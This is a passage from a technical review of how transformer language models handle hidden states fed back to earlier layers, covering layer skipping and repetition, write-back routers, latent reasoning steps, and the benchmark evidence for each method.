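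β z_d + a z_s = (β + a) z_d + aΔ

The two methods differ only in how much of the old state and the increment they include. Suppose z_d is (3, 0) and z_s is (3, 4), so Δ is (0, 4). Rescaled to length 3, the full state becomes (1.8, 2.4) and the increment becomes (0, 3). At the same α, the increment adds 25% more in the new direction, so some of its advantage could come just from that larger amount.

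A later test makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Ye and colleagues trained a small router, ReFlux, that chooses which pairs of layers to connect for each stretch of text and how strongly. With ReFlux, Gemma 3 4B reached a perplexity of 20.9 using increments and 22.1 using full states, even though the router could adjust the strength up to a fixed limit in both cases.

Lower perplexity may not mean better reasoning, and the 12B model's perplexity was unusually high to begin with, which suggests that it fit this text poorly and that almost any adjustment might have helped. The question-answering results are stronger evidence. Although the router was trained only on ordinary text, it raised Qwen3 8B's score from 44.5% to 49.5% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. Prompting the model to think step by step gave only 44.7%. On GSM8K,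 a set of school math problems, written reasoning helped more, raising accuracy from 88.6% to 91.8%, while ReFlux raised it to 90.4%. Ye and colleagues conclude that written steps mainly help when the model still has to compute something, while write-back helps when the model has a result but can't access it at the layer that needs it.

This version of ReFlux runs the model twice for each token. A second version passes the increment from one token to the early layers when the model processes the next token. This requires only one run per token and slows text generation by 2% to 8%. The second version kept most of the improvement, reaching 49.1% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. A late result from the previous token can therefore still help the early layers.

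Scale was still a problem in Qwen3, where researchers had previously seen no clear benefit from this kind of feedback. Adding a late-layer state changes the length of the target state, even when the late-layer state is rescaled first, and the layers above have learned to work with a particular length. Ye and colleagues say Gemma 3 is less affected because it also normalizes each sublayer's output. In Qwen3, they restored the target state's original length after the addition, and perplexity then fell by about 6%.

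### Do models follow the steps in order?

The idea that the middle entity arrives too late assumes that the model finds it before the answer. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on questions with up to four steps. For questions that the model answered correctly, they used Patchscopes to measure the earliest layer at which each entity became readable.

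On two-step questions, the middle entity appeared before the answer in Llama 3 8B on average, as expected. The middle entity appeared at the subject of the question around layer 5, and the answer appeared at the end of the question around layer 10. On four-step questions, the order reversed, with the answer readable at layer 4.2 and the first middle entity at layer 5.6. The answer came first in 37% of two-step questions, 46% of three-step questions and 70% of four-step questions.

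Liu and colleagues propose that shallow layers recall many possibly relevant entities at once, including candidates for the final answer, and that attention in deeper layers selects among them. On this view, the model fails a two-step question when its shallow layers don't recall the answer strongly enough, and back-patching helps because copying a deep-layer state into a shallow layer makes the right answer more likely to be recalled. The apparent step-by-step order would just be the most common pattern.

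The evidence for a reversal is weaker than the percentages make it appear. Patchscopes can produce a common country or city from a shallow state by chance, and that name may be the answer. When Liu and colleagues removed the outputs least similar to the question, the gap on four-step questions shrank to between 0.2 and 0.8 layers. In GPT-J, the answer still appeared later than the first middle entity on average. To test whether early recall also contributes to the answer, they disrupted shallow states near the end of the question. This lowered the probability of the correct answer substantially in GPT-J but much less in Llama 3.

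They didn't run back-patching themselves, so their explanation of it remains an interpretation, but it fits one of Biran and colleagues' results well. If the answer is already readable in many failed cases, copying the last position's state into an earlier layer may amplify that answer instead of supplying a missing fact. An experiment could separate the two explanations by copying only the part of the state that represents Lennon, or only the part that represents Ono. Under either explanation, the shallow layers must be able to use at least some of what a deeper state contains.

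### Which depths work together

The studies agree fairly well on where to insert a state. The best targets in Ye and colleagues' comparison lie between 15% and 36% of the model's depth. Target layers 6 to 16 of Vicuna are at 15% to 40%, Jan and colleagues' layer 8 is at 25%, and the layer that worked best for Back Attention is at about 19%. A target in this range leaves many layers to process the inserted state. Inserting a state lower down helps less, possibly because the model is still combining tokens into names and phrases there.

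The best source layer is harder to identify. In Ye and colleagues' models, it lies between 42% and 73% of the depth. In a small test with source and target five layers apart, Jan and colleagues got the best results from layers 10 to 12 of 32. They attribute the worse results from later layers to states becoming too specialized in predicting the next token. Back Attention used states from layers much closer to the top, but translated them with trained matrices.

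Similarity between two layers' states poorly predicts whether connecting the layers helps. States in neighboring layers point in nearly the same direction, but the most useful pairs were far apart, presumably because a neighboring layer's state adds little new information. When Ye and colleagues chose connections using only the geometry of the states, the model did worse than with no write-back.

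These results don't extend to the embedding layer. ReFlux could connect any two layer outputs but could not write to the input embeddings. Back Attention could write to them at layer 0, but that layer is in the range where its accuracy fluctuated widely. Ye and colleagues also kept most of the original early state and made only a modest addition to it, so the early layers received a vector close to their usual input, which is much easier to process than a late state alone.

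## Skipping, swapping and repeating layers in an unmodified model

Researchers can also change the order in which a model runs its layers. Layer 6 normally processes the output of layer 5. If researchers skip layer 5, layer 6 receives the output of layer 4 instead, which never happened during training. If the outputs of layers 4 and 5 had different formats, layer 6 would compute the wrong update, and the error would carry into every later layer. If the model still works, the two outputs probably share a format.

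### Running the layers in the wrong order

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) skipped and swapped layers in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. Skipping one middle layer or swapping two neighboring ones did little damage to the model's word predictions, while skipping one of the first layers was catastrophic. The researchers then rearranged longer stretches of middle layers and tested the model on science questions, common sense, math problems and word prediction.

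| Change to a stretch of middle layers | Effect on the scores as the stretch grew |
|---|---|
| Random order | Gradual decline, among the mildest |
| Reverse order | Gradual decline, somewhat steeper |
| All layers run on the same input, outputs averaged | Steeper than reverse order |
| Layers skipped | Steeper still |
| Every layer replaced by a copy of the center layer | By far the steepest, down to random guessing |

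The model did better with layers in reverse order than with those layers skipped. A reversed layer receives its input from a layer that normally comes after it. If that made its update noise, skipping would have worked better, so the reversed layers must still have added something useful. Almost every change hurt math and abstract reasoning the most, which suggests that layer order matters more when a task has steps that depend on each other.

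Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found the same division in GPT-2 and Pythia models. They deleted each layer in turn and swapped each pair of adjacent layers. The models kept most of their accuracy when the change was away from either end of the model, and swapping two layers there did less harm than deleting one. Deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the predictions, as did swapping the last two layers in Pythia.

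Lad and colleagues hypothesize from these and other measurements that models process text in four overlapping stages. The first layers combine tokens into words and names, and the next ones build features such as facts about an entity. From about the middle, the model converts these features into candidate next tokens, and the last layers remove candidates that no longer fit.

They also infer that the first layer acts more like an extension of the embedding than an ordinary layer. In Pythia, attention and the feed-forward sublayer run in parallel, so the first feed-forward sublayer depends only on the current token. Skipping the first layer gives the rest of the model vectors unlike any it has learned to process. The format shared by the middle layers therefore probably differs from that of the input embeddings. Even if a state from layer 20 works at layer 15, it may not work as input to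 the first layer.

### Shared format or small updates

A layer that hardly changes the state can be skipped with little effect, whatever format the model uses. For example, if the residual stream has length 20 and a layer adds an update of length 1 at a right angle to it, skipping that layer turns the next layer's input by only about three degrees. Because the stream grows with depth, such relatively small updates are more common in later layers. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that later layers of standard pre-norm models contribute less to the final output. In the paper's own baseline, predictions read from intermediate layers on a variable-tracking task stopped improving well before the top layer.

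Sun and colleagues cite the high cosine similarity between states in different middle layers as evidence of a shared format, but similarity would also be high if each layer changed the state only slightly. Raw cosine similarity also depends on the average state at each layer, a weakness that *Similarity of neural networks representations* (2026) points out. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves vectors that point in opposite directions.

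Small updates can't explain all the results, though. Replacing the middle layers with copies of one middle layer was much worse than leaving them out, which wouldn't happen if these layers did almost nothing. An update that is harmless once can add up when repeated. In the example above, ten updates in the same direction would turn the state by about 27 degrees. The different layers must therefore contribute different things, and the success of the reversed layers shows that they can do so even when their input comes from the wrong depth. The small size of each update probably explains much of why skipping a single layer is safe, but only a shared format explains why a misplaced layer is better than none.

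### A leaderboard winner with seven repeated layers

Repeating a block of layers feeds the full state from the block's last layer back into its first layer. The state then passes through the block again before continuing to the layers above.

In *LLM Neuroanatomy* (2026), David Noel Ng describes repeating seven middle layers of Qwen2-72B without changing any weights, using two gaming graphics cards. The resulting model reached first place on the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard in mid-2024. Ng chose which layers to repeat using a small set of math questions and a test of emotional understanding, not the leaderboard's six benchmarks, so the high ranking is unlikely to come from tuning to those benchmarks.

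In *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, a post on the forum Hacker News, Ng reported that repeating a single layer did nothing and that repeating blocks much longer than seven layers made the model worse. He suggested that training creates circuits of about seven layers that work only as a whole.

His later tests on Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers, fit that idea less well. For *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026), he searched thousands of arrangements using 16 math questions and 16 social scenarios, then retested 397 of them on 120 math questions and 139 social scenarios. The arrangements with the best balance of score and added size all repeated a single block of layers in the middle of the model. But repeating layer 33 alone raised the social scenario score by 0.095, almost as much as the 0.101 gained by repeating layers 26 to 33. The math score rose by 0.018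 with layer 33 alone and by 0.028 with the full block. The larger math gain equals about three more correct answers out of 120, and picking the best of 397 arrangements by score somewhat overstates how good it is.

Ng thinks a block can be repeated when its inputs and outputs are similar enough for the output to be fed back in without a serious mismatch. To look for such a region, he compared the model's states for a factual sentence and a line of poetry, each in English and Chinese. After he subtracted the average state at each layer, states between about layers 10 and 50 grouped by content rather than language. Language mattered more at both ends of the model. This fits the location of the useful blocks, but four sentences are very little evidence. Subtracting the average of so few states also forces some pairs to look opposed, because the remainders have to add up to zero.

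### Why plain repetition drifts

In other tests, plain repetition lowered scores. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, ran blocks of layers in Gemma 2 2B three times, trying every combination of first and last layer. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, every combination scored below the unmodified model, and some scored close to chance.

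Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, explain this with an analogy to numerical integration. A block g turns a state x into x plus an update, F(x) = g(x) − x. This has the same form as one step of Euler's method, which follows a curve by repeatedly moving a short distance in the current direction. The layers above the block have learned to process the state after one full step. Running the block twice takes two full steps, which carries the state past the point those layers expect. Chen and colleagues therefore divide the original step into K smaller ones:

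x(k+1) = x(k) + (1/K) · F(x(k))

Suppose the state is a single number, initially 0, and the block's update is F(x) = 1 − 0.5x. One normal pass gives 1. A second full pass adds 0.5, giving 1.5. Two half steps instead move the state to 0.5 and then to 0.875, which is close to the 1 that the upper layers normally receive. In their main method, Chen and colleagues also average this result with the normal output g(x), which brings it even closer to 1.

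The analogy explains why small steps are safer but not why they should improve the answers. Two half steps approximate the underlying curve better than one full step, but training fitted the upper layers to the result of the full step, not to the exact curve. Any improvement must therefore come from what the block computes differently when it receives a partly updated state.

Lys and colleagues instead average the states from all passes so far, including the normal one. After one extra pass, the model continues from the midpoint between the old and new states. Like Chen and colleagues' method, this limits changes in both the length and the direction of the state, so we can't tell from its success whether a mismatch in scale or in coordinates caused the original harm.

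Repeating layers causes another problem in mixture-of-experts models. Each layer in these models sends a token to a few specialized subnetworks, and if the token's state has changed slightly, the layer can send it to different ones on the next pass. Chen and colleagues reduced this switching by repeating each layer separately before moving to the next.

### How much the extra passes help

The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the models in the two studies. GPQA-Main consists of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

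| Model | Benchmark | Method | Unmodified | With repeated block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | MMLU-Pro | Smaller steps | 57.1 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | GPQA-Main | Smaller steps | 33.7 | 35.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | MMLU-Pro | Smaller steps | 31.6 | 32.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | GSM8K | Averaging | 25.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | MMLU | Averaging | 72.2 | 72.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | MMLU | Averaging | 34.5 | 34.0 |

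Chen and colleagues' figures come from the best configuration for each model family, so they somewhat overstate the benefit. Qwen3 30B provides a better test because the researchers chose which layers to use before scoring anything. All eight of its accuracy scores rose, by 0.2 to 1.1 points. Of the 45 combinations of model and benchmark, 27 improved by more than 0.3 points and six got worse by more than that.

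Lys and colleagues' gains are mostly smaller than the margins of error they report for each score. The uncertainty about the difference is probably smaller than those margins, because both versions answered the same questions. They also replaced the loop's contribution with random noise of the same size. On GSM8K, Gemma 2 2B scored 24.8% with noise, 25.0% unmodified and 26.0% with the loop. Since random noise barely changed the score, the fact that a model still works with an averaged loop is little evidence about whether its layers share a format. The loop's small advantage over noise is better evidence that the block did something useful with its own output.

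In *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026), a small network called a router chooses which layers a frozen model skips or repeats for each question. On five sets of math questions, it raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy by between 0.8 and 3.5 points. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) reproduced the method in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* and found that the gain came from repairing the format of the answers. One fixed arrangement of layers repaired the format better than the router did. When the prompt already ensured the right format, the router's first choice was the normal layer order in all six models.

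When Westerhoff and colleagues instead ran a separate search for each question, they still found arrangements that corrected many wrong answers. But the search could check each arrangement against the known answer, an advantage that also inflated the success rates for back-patching. The corrections were also fragile, since undoing one of several skips or repeats usually brought the error back.

An extra pass also takes time that could instead go to running a larger model or generating several answers. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, repeated a block of Qwen3-8B with smaller steps, which required a quarter more computation per token. Accuracy rose from 89.4% to 91.4% on GSM8K and from 76.0% to 76.6% on MATH-500, a set of harder math problems, but neither change was statistically significant. The unmodified Qwen3-14B took about 1.3 times as long as the looped model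 and reached 80.2% on MATH-500. A slower loop, which took 1.7 times as long as the normal 8B model, still gained less than one point on MATH-500, whereas taking a majority vote over several answers added four to five.

The small gain was also similar to what a little ordinary training provides. After Sukthanker and Cameron gave the looped and unlooped 8B models the same short training, the two models' scores differed by less than one point on every benchmark. These comparisons suggest that a second pass through a middle block adds little computation that the model lacked, but they don't test whether layers are compatible with each other.

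### Where the boundaries lie

The location of the layers that tolerate repetition is better evidence about their formats than the size of the gains. Westerhoff and colleagues repeated and skipped every possible block of consecutive layers in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, and tested each version on questions from six subject areas of MMLU-Pro. They repeated blocks without damping, so the first layer of the block received the last layer's output in full.

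They also measured how similar the layers are by obtaining a probability distribution over next tokens at each depth, as the logit lens does, and comparing the distributions from every pair of depths. Both experiments showed a boundary at layer 6. Accuracy collapsed when the researchers repeated or skipped a block with layers on both sides of it. Beyond a second boundary, at layer 25, the layers were similar to one another, and skipping them had little effect. The best block to repeat was layers 18 to 22, which raised accuracy slightly.

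Similarity thus predicted quite well which blocks the model could repeat or lose. Westerhoff and colleagues call the result correlational, and it comes from one model and one benchmark. Their measure also captures only differences that appear after unembedding. In early layers, where the logit lens mostly produces noise, two states could hold the same information in the same format and still give different distributions. The repetition experiment doesn't depend on this measure, so it is the stronger evidence for a boundary at layer 6.

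Sukthanker and Cameron's experiment on the same model supports that boundary. They moved a window of seven layers upward through Qwen3-8B, two layers at a time, and ran the layers in it twice with smaller steps. All 17 versions use the same amount of compute, so differences between them must come from the position of the window. They scored each version by its average accuracy on GSM8K, MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro.

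| Where the repeated window started | Effect on average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First seven layers | Destroyed the model |
| Layers 8 to 16 | Improved it |
| Higher layers | No effect or some harm |

The boundary therefore doesn't result only from Westerhoff and colleagues' questions or from undamped repetition. Repeating blocks near the bottom failed even with damping. This model's early layers apparently change their input so much that even a mixture of a block's input and output no longer works as input.

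Even in the middle, the match is imperfect. When Sukthanker and Cameron removed the damping from their best seven-layer block, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 76.3% to 54.0%. Westerhoff and colleagues' undamped five-layer block improved accuracy, but on multiple-choice questions. A written solution can be hundreds of tokens long, so a slight distortion has many more chances to cause an error. The difference in block length may also matter.

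The useful region is at a similar depth in many other models. Chen and colleagues put the center of the best block at about 45–60% of the depth in most of the models they tested, though it was lower in some small ones. Lys and colleagues' best blocks lay within about 40–60%. Similarity between layers may predict what a model tolerates better than what benefits it, because a state can be similar enough to its new layer's usual input to do no harm and yet contain nothing new. This could explain why similarity was a poor guide to which connections helped in Ye and colleagues' write-back experiments.

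Two newer models, the 4B and 9B base versions of Qwen3.5, are an exception. Sukthanker and Cameron's search found that the best eight-layer window in these models was at the very start of the network, and that windows starting at layers 13 to 20 made predictions worse. This may be partly because three-quarters of the layers use a different form of attention, but Ng found useful blocks in the middle of the larger Qwen3.5-27B. The search also measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they answered questions.

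Such scores can mislead when the unmodified model is overconfident, as Qwen3-1.7B was. One loop reduced its perplexity by 17%, but making the unmodified model's probabilities less extreme reduced perplexity by 27% without any loop. When Sukthanker and Cameron adjusted both versions in this way, the looped one was 12% worse. They used the adjusted measure in their searches, including those on Qwen3.5, so this problem doesn't explain the exception. The same adjustment would be a useful check on the perplexity gains from Ye and colleagues' write-back.

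The boundaries also depend on how a model was trained. Kapl and colleagues studied models that start shallow and grow during training, as developers repeatedly insert copies of the middle layers that then develop separately. Repeating a middle block of a finished model as much as doubled its accuracy on some simple reasoning tasks, even though the model had never run any layer twice during training. This is probably because a copied layer starts with weights that learned to work at a slightly different depth. Models that train with repeated layers from the start can adapt to them much more directly.

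### The length of the step back

The successful loops all move a state down only a small part of the stack. A seven-layer block in Qwen3-8B covers 19% of its depth, and Ng's best block on the small question sets covered 17% of Qwen3.5-27B. The state also stays at the same position in the text, with the usual context from the keys and values of earlier tokens. A late state used as an input token would have to move from the top of the stack to the bottom and into a new position.

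Chen and colleagues tested longer steps in Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers. They ran each block twice with half steps and averaged accuracy over 16 benchmarks.

| Layers in the repeated block | Average accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56.1% | +0.6 |
| 6 | 54.7% | −0.8 |
| 12 | 54.9% | −0.6 |
| 28 (all) | 27.8% | −27.7 |

The small losses for 6 and 12 layers show that a state can move down by almost half the stack with little damage if the block starts above the lowest layers and the step is damped. Performance collapsed when the block included the entire stack. On the second pass, the first layer then received the midpoint between the original embedding and the last layer's output. Late states are usually much longer vectors than embeddings, so this midpoint probably pointed in nearly the same direction as the late state.

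This experiment comes closer than the others to feeding a late state into the first layer, but it has three problems. The midpoint's norm was probably far too large for the early layers' updates to change its direction much. The midpoint may also have encoded information along different directions from an ordinary embedding, and it contained a prediction, whereas the first layer normally receives a token. Rescaling the midpoint to the norm of an ordinary embedding would have removed the first problem and shown how much of the collapse was due to the other two.

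## Feeding the last hidden state back as the next token without retraining the model for it

Looping all 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B ruined the model, but some methods deliberately feed the last layer's output back to the first. They use the final hidden state at one position as the input embedding at the next, instead of choosing a token and looking up its embedding. Coconut, a 2024 method, trains the model to handle such inputs. Researchers have also tried to adapt the state to a model without that training by rescaling it, multiplying it by a fixed matrix, or replacing it with an average of token embeddings.

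### How much longer the last hidden state is

*Fill the GAP* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in size in Monet-7B, a version of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Monet answers questions about images, and while reasoning it can produce continuous vectors that stand for extra visual information. It makes each vector by feeding back its last hidden state, taken after the final normalization.

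That normalization doesn't bring the state to the size of an embedding. It scales the state so that a typical entry has size 1, then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. In Monet, the vector of gains has length 240.7, so states come out with roughly that length. They are about 290 times as long as a text embedding and 4.7 times as long as an image embedding, one of the vectors that the image encoder supplies as input.

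Although each sublayer normalizes its input, the size still matters, because an update turns a long vector less than a short one. An update of length u at a right angle to a state h turns it by

angle = arctan(u / ‖h‖)

For example, an update of length 1 turns a text embedding by about 50 degrees but a fed-back state by only about a quarter of a degree. Ten such updates in the same direction would turn the fed-back state by only 2.4 degrees. Real updates vary in length and direction, and one that points partly backward can turn a short vector by more than 50 degrees. Still, the early layers can probably change a state of this size very little.

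An inserted state's length doesn't necessarily make it unusable. The same update turns an image embedding by only about one degree, and the model can use images, though it learned to do so in training and the image encoder has already processed the picture before the first layer receives it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept inserted states long on purpose, hoping that they would pass through the early layers nearly unchanged. The length becomes a problem when the early layers are supposed to process the state as they would a token.

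### Correcting only the size

To test whether size matters in practice, Miao and colleagues shortened Monet's fed-back vectors without any further training:

ṽ = n̄ · v / ‖v‖

Here v is the vector that Monet would normally feed back, and n̄ is a running average of the lengths of the image embeddings in the question. The table shows accuracy in percent on HRBench4K, which tests perception of detail in high-resolution images, and MathVista, which consists of math problems with pictures.

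| Model | HRBench4K | MathVista | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no fed-back vectors | 68.13 | 68.50 | 68.32 |
| Monet-7B | 70.75 | 61.30 | 66.03 |
| Monet-7B with rescaled vectors | 71.63 | 63.30 | 67.46 |

Rescaling does not change the vector's direction, so the improvement is evidence of a scale mismatch. But the improvement was small, and on average the rescaled version still scored below the original model, which does not feed hidden states back.

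Monet had already trained on fed-back states. Its weights had adapted to long vectors, so shortening them could easily have hurt performance. The improvement is therefore stronger evidence than its size suggests. For the same reason, the test can't show how much rescaling would help a model without such training. Even after rescaling, the vector's direction and content would differ from the inputs that model was trained on.

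Miao and colleagues also blame the mismatch for Monet's weaker reasoning. Monet averaged 48.0 across three reasoning scores, compared with 52.6 for the original model. But when they trained the original model on detailed image descriptions without any fed-back vectors, as a control, its average fell to 47.2. This suggests that additional training can damage reasoning by itself.

### A learned projection into the input space

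Miao and colleagues' own method, GAP, doesn't feed the hidden state back directly. They first used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which real image embeddings vary most. Of 3,584 possible directions, 629 account for 95% of the variation. A small trained network converts the last hidden state into 629 coefficients c, and the next input is

v = Pc + μ

The columns of P are the 629 directions, and μ is the average image embedding. GAP corrects both coordinates and scale. Its output always lies in the part of the input space that contains most of the variation among image embeddings, and in the researchers' measurements it also had about the right length.

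The network also changes the vector's content. It learns during training to predict the embeddings of a helpful extra image, so the vector fed back in no longer carries a next-token prediction. Miao and colleagues train the language model along with the network, so GAP shows what an adapted model can do with these vectors, but not whether an ordinary model could use them.

They tested the parts of the method separately. Selective training uses fed-back vectors only on questions that the original model got wrong in all eight attempts.

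| Version | Perception, average of three benchmarks | Reasoning, average of three scores |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.7 | 52.6 |
| Trained network without PCA | 59.4 | 49.2 |
| Trained network without PCA, selective training | 59.8 | 50.1 |
| Trained network with PCA | 60.4 | 52.5 |
| Trained network with PCA, selective training (GAP) | 61.5 | 54.0 |

PCA raised the reasoning average by more than three points, with or without selective training. The reason is less certain, because restricting the output to fewer directions also makes the network simpler and less likely to overfit. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully tested random directions as a control. They also tried 265 and 381 directions, but these versions beat the unrestricted network by less than 0.2 points on average across three benchmarks. Only the version with 629 directions was clearly better,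 by 1.7 points.

Another experiment tested whether the content of the vectors matters. On HRBench4K and MathVista, GAP averaged 72.1%. When the researchers stopped the trained model from producing any vectors, it still averaged 70.3%, two points above the original model, so about half of GAP's gain came from training alone. They then replaced the coefficients with random numbers. The average was 69.7%, slightly lower than with no vectors, even though the random vectors were the right size and in the right part of the input space.

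### A fixed matrix from output vectors to input vectors

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed a correction that requires no training. In their system, LatentMAS, several copies of a model take roles such as planner, critic and solver. Each copy reasons by feeding its last hidden state back as input for a set number of steps, then passes its stored keys and values to the next copy. Only the last copy writes text.

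Before feeding a state h back, the model multiplies it by a matrix W_a. To find this matrix, Zou and colleagues use the two vectors that the model already has for every token. One is the input embedding, a row of the matrix W_in. The other is the output vector, a row of the unembedding matrix W_out, and a state that points along it gives that token a high score. W_a should turn each token's output vector into its input embedding. A vocabulary has many more tokens than a vector has entries, so no matrix can do this perfectly for all of them. The researchers therefore minimize the total squared error:

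min ‖βW_out W_a − W_in‖²

The number β corrects for the larger size of hidden states. Setting the derivative to zero gives

W_a = (1/β)(W_outᵀW_out)⁻¹W_outᵀW_in = (1/β)W_out⁺W_in

where W_out⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W_out.

Suppose the output vectors for "cat" and "dog" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), their input embeddings are (0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0), and β is 1. W_a then swaps the two entries and divides them by ten. A state of (3, 1), which favors "cat", becomes (0.1, 0.3), which is three times the embedding of "cat" plus the embedding of "dog".

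Some models use the same matrix W for input and output. If the columns of W are linearly independent, WᵀW has an inverse and the formula reduces to

W_a = (1/β)(WᵀW)⁻¹WᵀW = I/β

In such a model, W_a rescales the state without changing its direction. *LatentLens* (2026) describes the map as widely used and gives it without β. In that version, a model with a shared matrix receives its last hidden state unchanged.

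W_a corrects the scale and, in models with separate input and output matrices, the coordinate mismatch between output vectors and input embeddings. It turns a state that predicts "Obama" into something close to the embedding of "Obama", much as ordinary decoding does. But the fit uses only token vectors, so it gives no reason to expect that other content in the state will end up where the early layers can use it. Zou and colleagues prove that W_a brings hidden states close to the distribution of embeddings, but they assume that every hidden state is a weighted sum of output vectors and that the matching input is the same weighted sum of input embeddings.

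They also calculate that one latent step in Qwen3-8B could carry as much information as 377 tokens of text. The calculation assumes that every dimension of the state corresponds to an independent feature that can be positive, negative or absent. It doesn't measure how much of that information the early layers can use.

### What LatentMAS gains from latent steps

Plots of the states before and after the correction show that W_a moves them close to ordinary embeddings, as designed. The accuracy results are better evidence. Adding W_a raised accuracy by 2.3% to 5.3% on three benchmarks, so the system kept most of its accuracy even when the model fed back uncorrected states. Perhaps the early layers can make some use of such states, or perhaps the fed-back vectors matter less to the final answer than the prompts, the stored keys and values, and the text that the last copy writes.

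Zou and colleagues tried to separate these influences in experiments on Qwen3-8B. The table gives accuracy in percent on school math problems (GSM8K), Python programming tasks (MBPP+) and medical exam questions (MedQA).

| System | GSM8K | MBPP+ | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 81.1 | 64.8 | 53.0 |
| Copies that reason and communicate in text | 92.3 | 69.5 | 75.0 |
| Latent reasoning, communication in text | 85.5 | 66.4 | 65.9 |
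| Reasoning in text, latent communication | 90.1 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| LatentMAS | 93.8 | 74.6 | 75.3 |

Latent reasoning did worst when the copies had to communicate in text, but these copies could pass on only the last 128 tokens they wrote, so the comparison is not quite fair. Varying the number of latent steps gives better evidence. In Qwen3-14B, accuracy generally rose up to about 40 to 80 steps and then leveled off or fell. The added steps seem to help, although part of the benefit could come from the extra computation at each new position rather than from what the vectors contain. Random vectors, like those Miao and colleagues used, would be a good control.

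In *SkillMem*, Zhu, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) reran LatentMAS as a baseline for their own system. With Qwen3-8B, LatentMAS beat the text-based copies on all six benchmarks. With Qwen3-4B, it scored only 72.4% on GSM8K, against 89.4% for the text-based copies. Zou and colleagues had measured 88.2% and 89.8%, respectively. On difficult science questions with four answer options, the 4B version scored 18.0%, which is worse than guessing, so many of its answers may have been in an unusable form. Zhu and colleagues' own system takes eight latent steps per copy, and if they used the same number for the baseline, the shorter reasoning could explain part of the difference from Zou and colleagues' results. Either way, the method's success depends heavily on the model and the settings.

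### Latent steps before written reasoning

*LaTER* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same matrix in a single model. The model first takes latent steps, then writes out its reasoning as usual, with the keys and values from the latent steps still available. At each latent step, *LaTER* also applies the unembedding to see which token the model would have written, but doesn't feed that token back. The model switches to text when the top token is a stop marker or when the entropy of the prediction exceeds 7. Assuming natural logarithms, an entropy of 7 is equivalent to a choice among about 1,100 equally likely tokens.

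The table shows accuracy in percent without and with the latent steps. AIME 2025 consists of competition math problems.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-14B | OLMo3-32B-Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 33.3 → 30.0 | 70.0 → 73.3 | 60.0 → 60.0 |
| MATH-500 | 82.6 → 79.8 | 93.4 → 97.2 | 97.6 → 93.6 |
| GSM8K | 76.7 → 78.6 | 92.7 → 93.2 | 94.3 → 96.5 |
| GPQA | 39.9 → 41.9 | 62.6 → 60.6 | 61.6 → 60.1 |
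| MBPP+ | 67.1 → 69.3 | 82.0 → 79.6 | 82.5 → 80.9 |

Li and colleagues made 21 such comparisons, including those on two further benchmarks. Accuracy rose in nine, fell in nine and stayed the same in three, and the average change was −0.3 points. Token use fell more consistently, in 19 of the 21 comparisons, even when each latent step counts as a token. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-14B's average fell from 15,730 tokens to 10,661.

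The gain on AIME 2025 is one problem out of 30, and Li and colleagues had compared several entropy thresholds on the same problems. When the model instead took a fixed number of latent steps, its best score was 63.3%, two problems below the baseline. A strong model evidently still works after a few dozen states are fed back, but there is little evidence that this makes it more accurate.

Entropy tended to rise during the latent steps, which Li and colleagues interpret as a broad search for a solution. The vectors might instead be gradually drifting away from the kind of input the model was trained on, making its predictions vague. Li and colleagues argue against mere drift because the top token, at first often an empty string or a line break, frequently becomes a stop marker after more steps. This shows that the states remain connected to the model's ordinary predictions, but not that the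 model is searching, since a model not trained on such input might also predict the end of the text when the input stops making sense.

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B to use latent steps and replaced W_a with a learned network. This version solved 80.0% of the AIME problems, compared with 73.3% for a model trained on the same data without latent steps.

Judging by their baseline, part of LatentMAS's advantage probably comes from saving space under a tight token limit. They let a single Qwen3-14B write up to about 38,000 tokens, and it scored 82.0% on MBPP+ and 90.8% on HumanEval+, another programming test. Zou and colleagues limited models to 4,096 tokens on these tests. Under that limit, the single model scored 68.5% and 76.8%, and LatentMAS scored 75.7% and 86.5%. The two groups' settings may also differ in other ways.

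### Feeding back an average of token embeddings

Two methods from 2025 avoid the mismatches in scale and coordinates by never feeding back a hidden state. In Soft Thinking, the model computes its usual probabilities for the next token and uses them to average the input embeddings:

e(p) = Σ pᵢeᵢ

Here eᵢ is the embedding of token i and pᵢ is its probability. If the model gives "river" 60% and "stream" 40%, the next input is 0.6 times the embedding of "river" plus 0.4 times that of "stream". Mixture of Inputs works similarly, but also samples a token and treats it as evidence, which shifts the weights toward that token.

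Such an average can't be longer than the longest embedding in it, and it uses the same directions as ordinary input. These methods also largely avoid the content mismatch, but they keep only the prediction and discard everything else in the hidden state. Unlike ordinary decoding, they let the next input represent several candidates at once.

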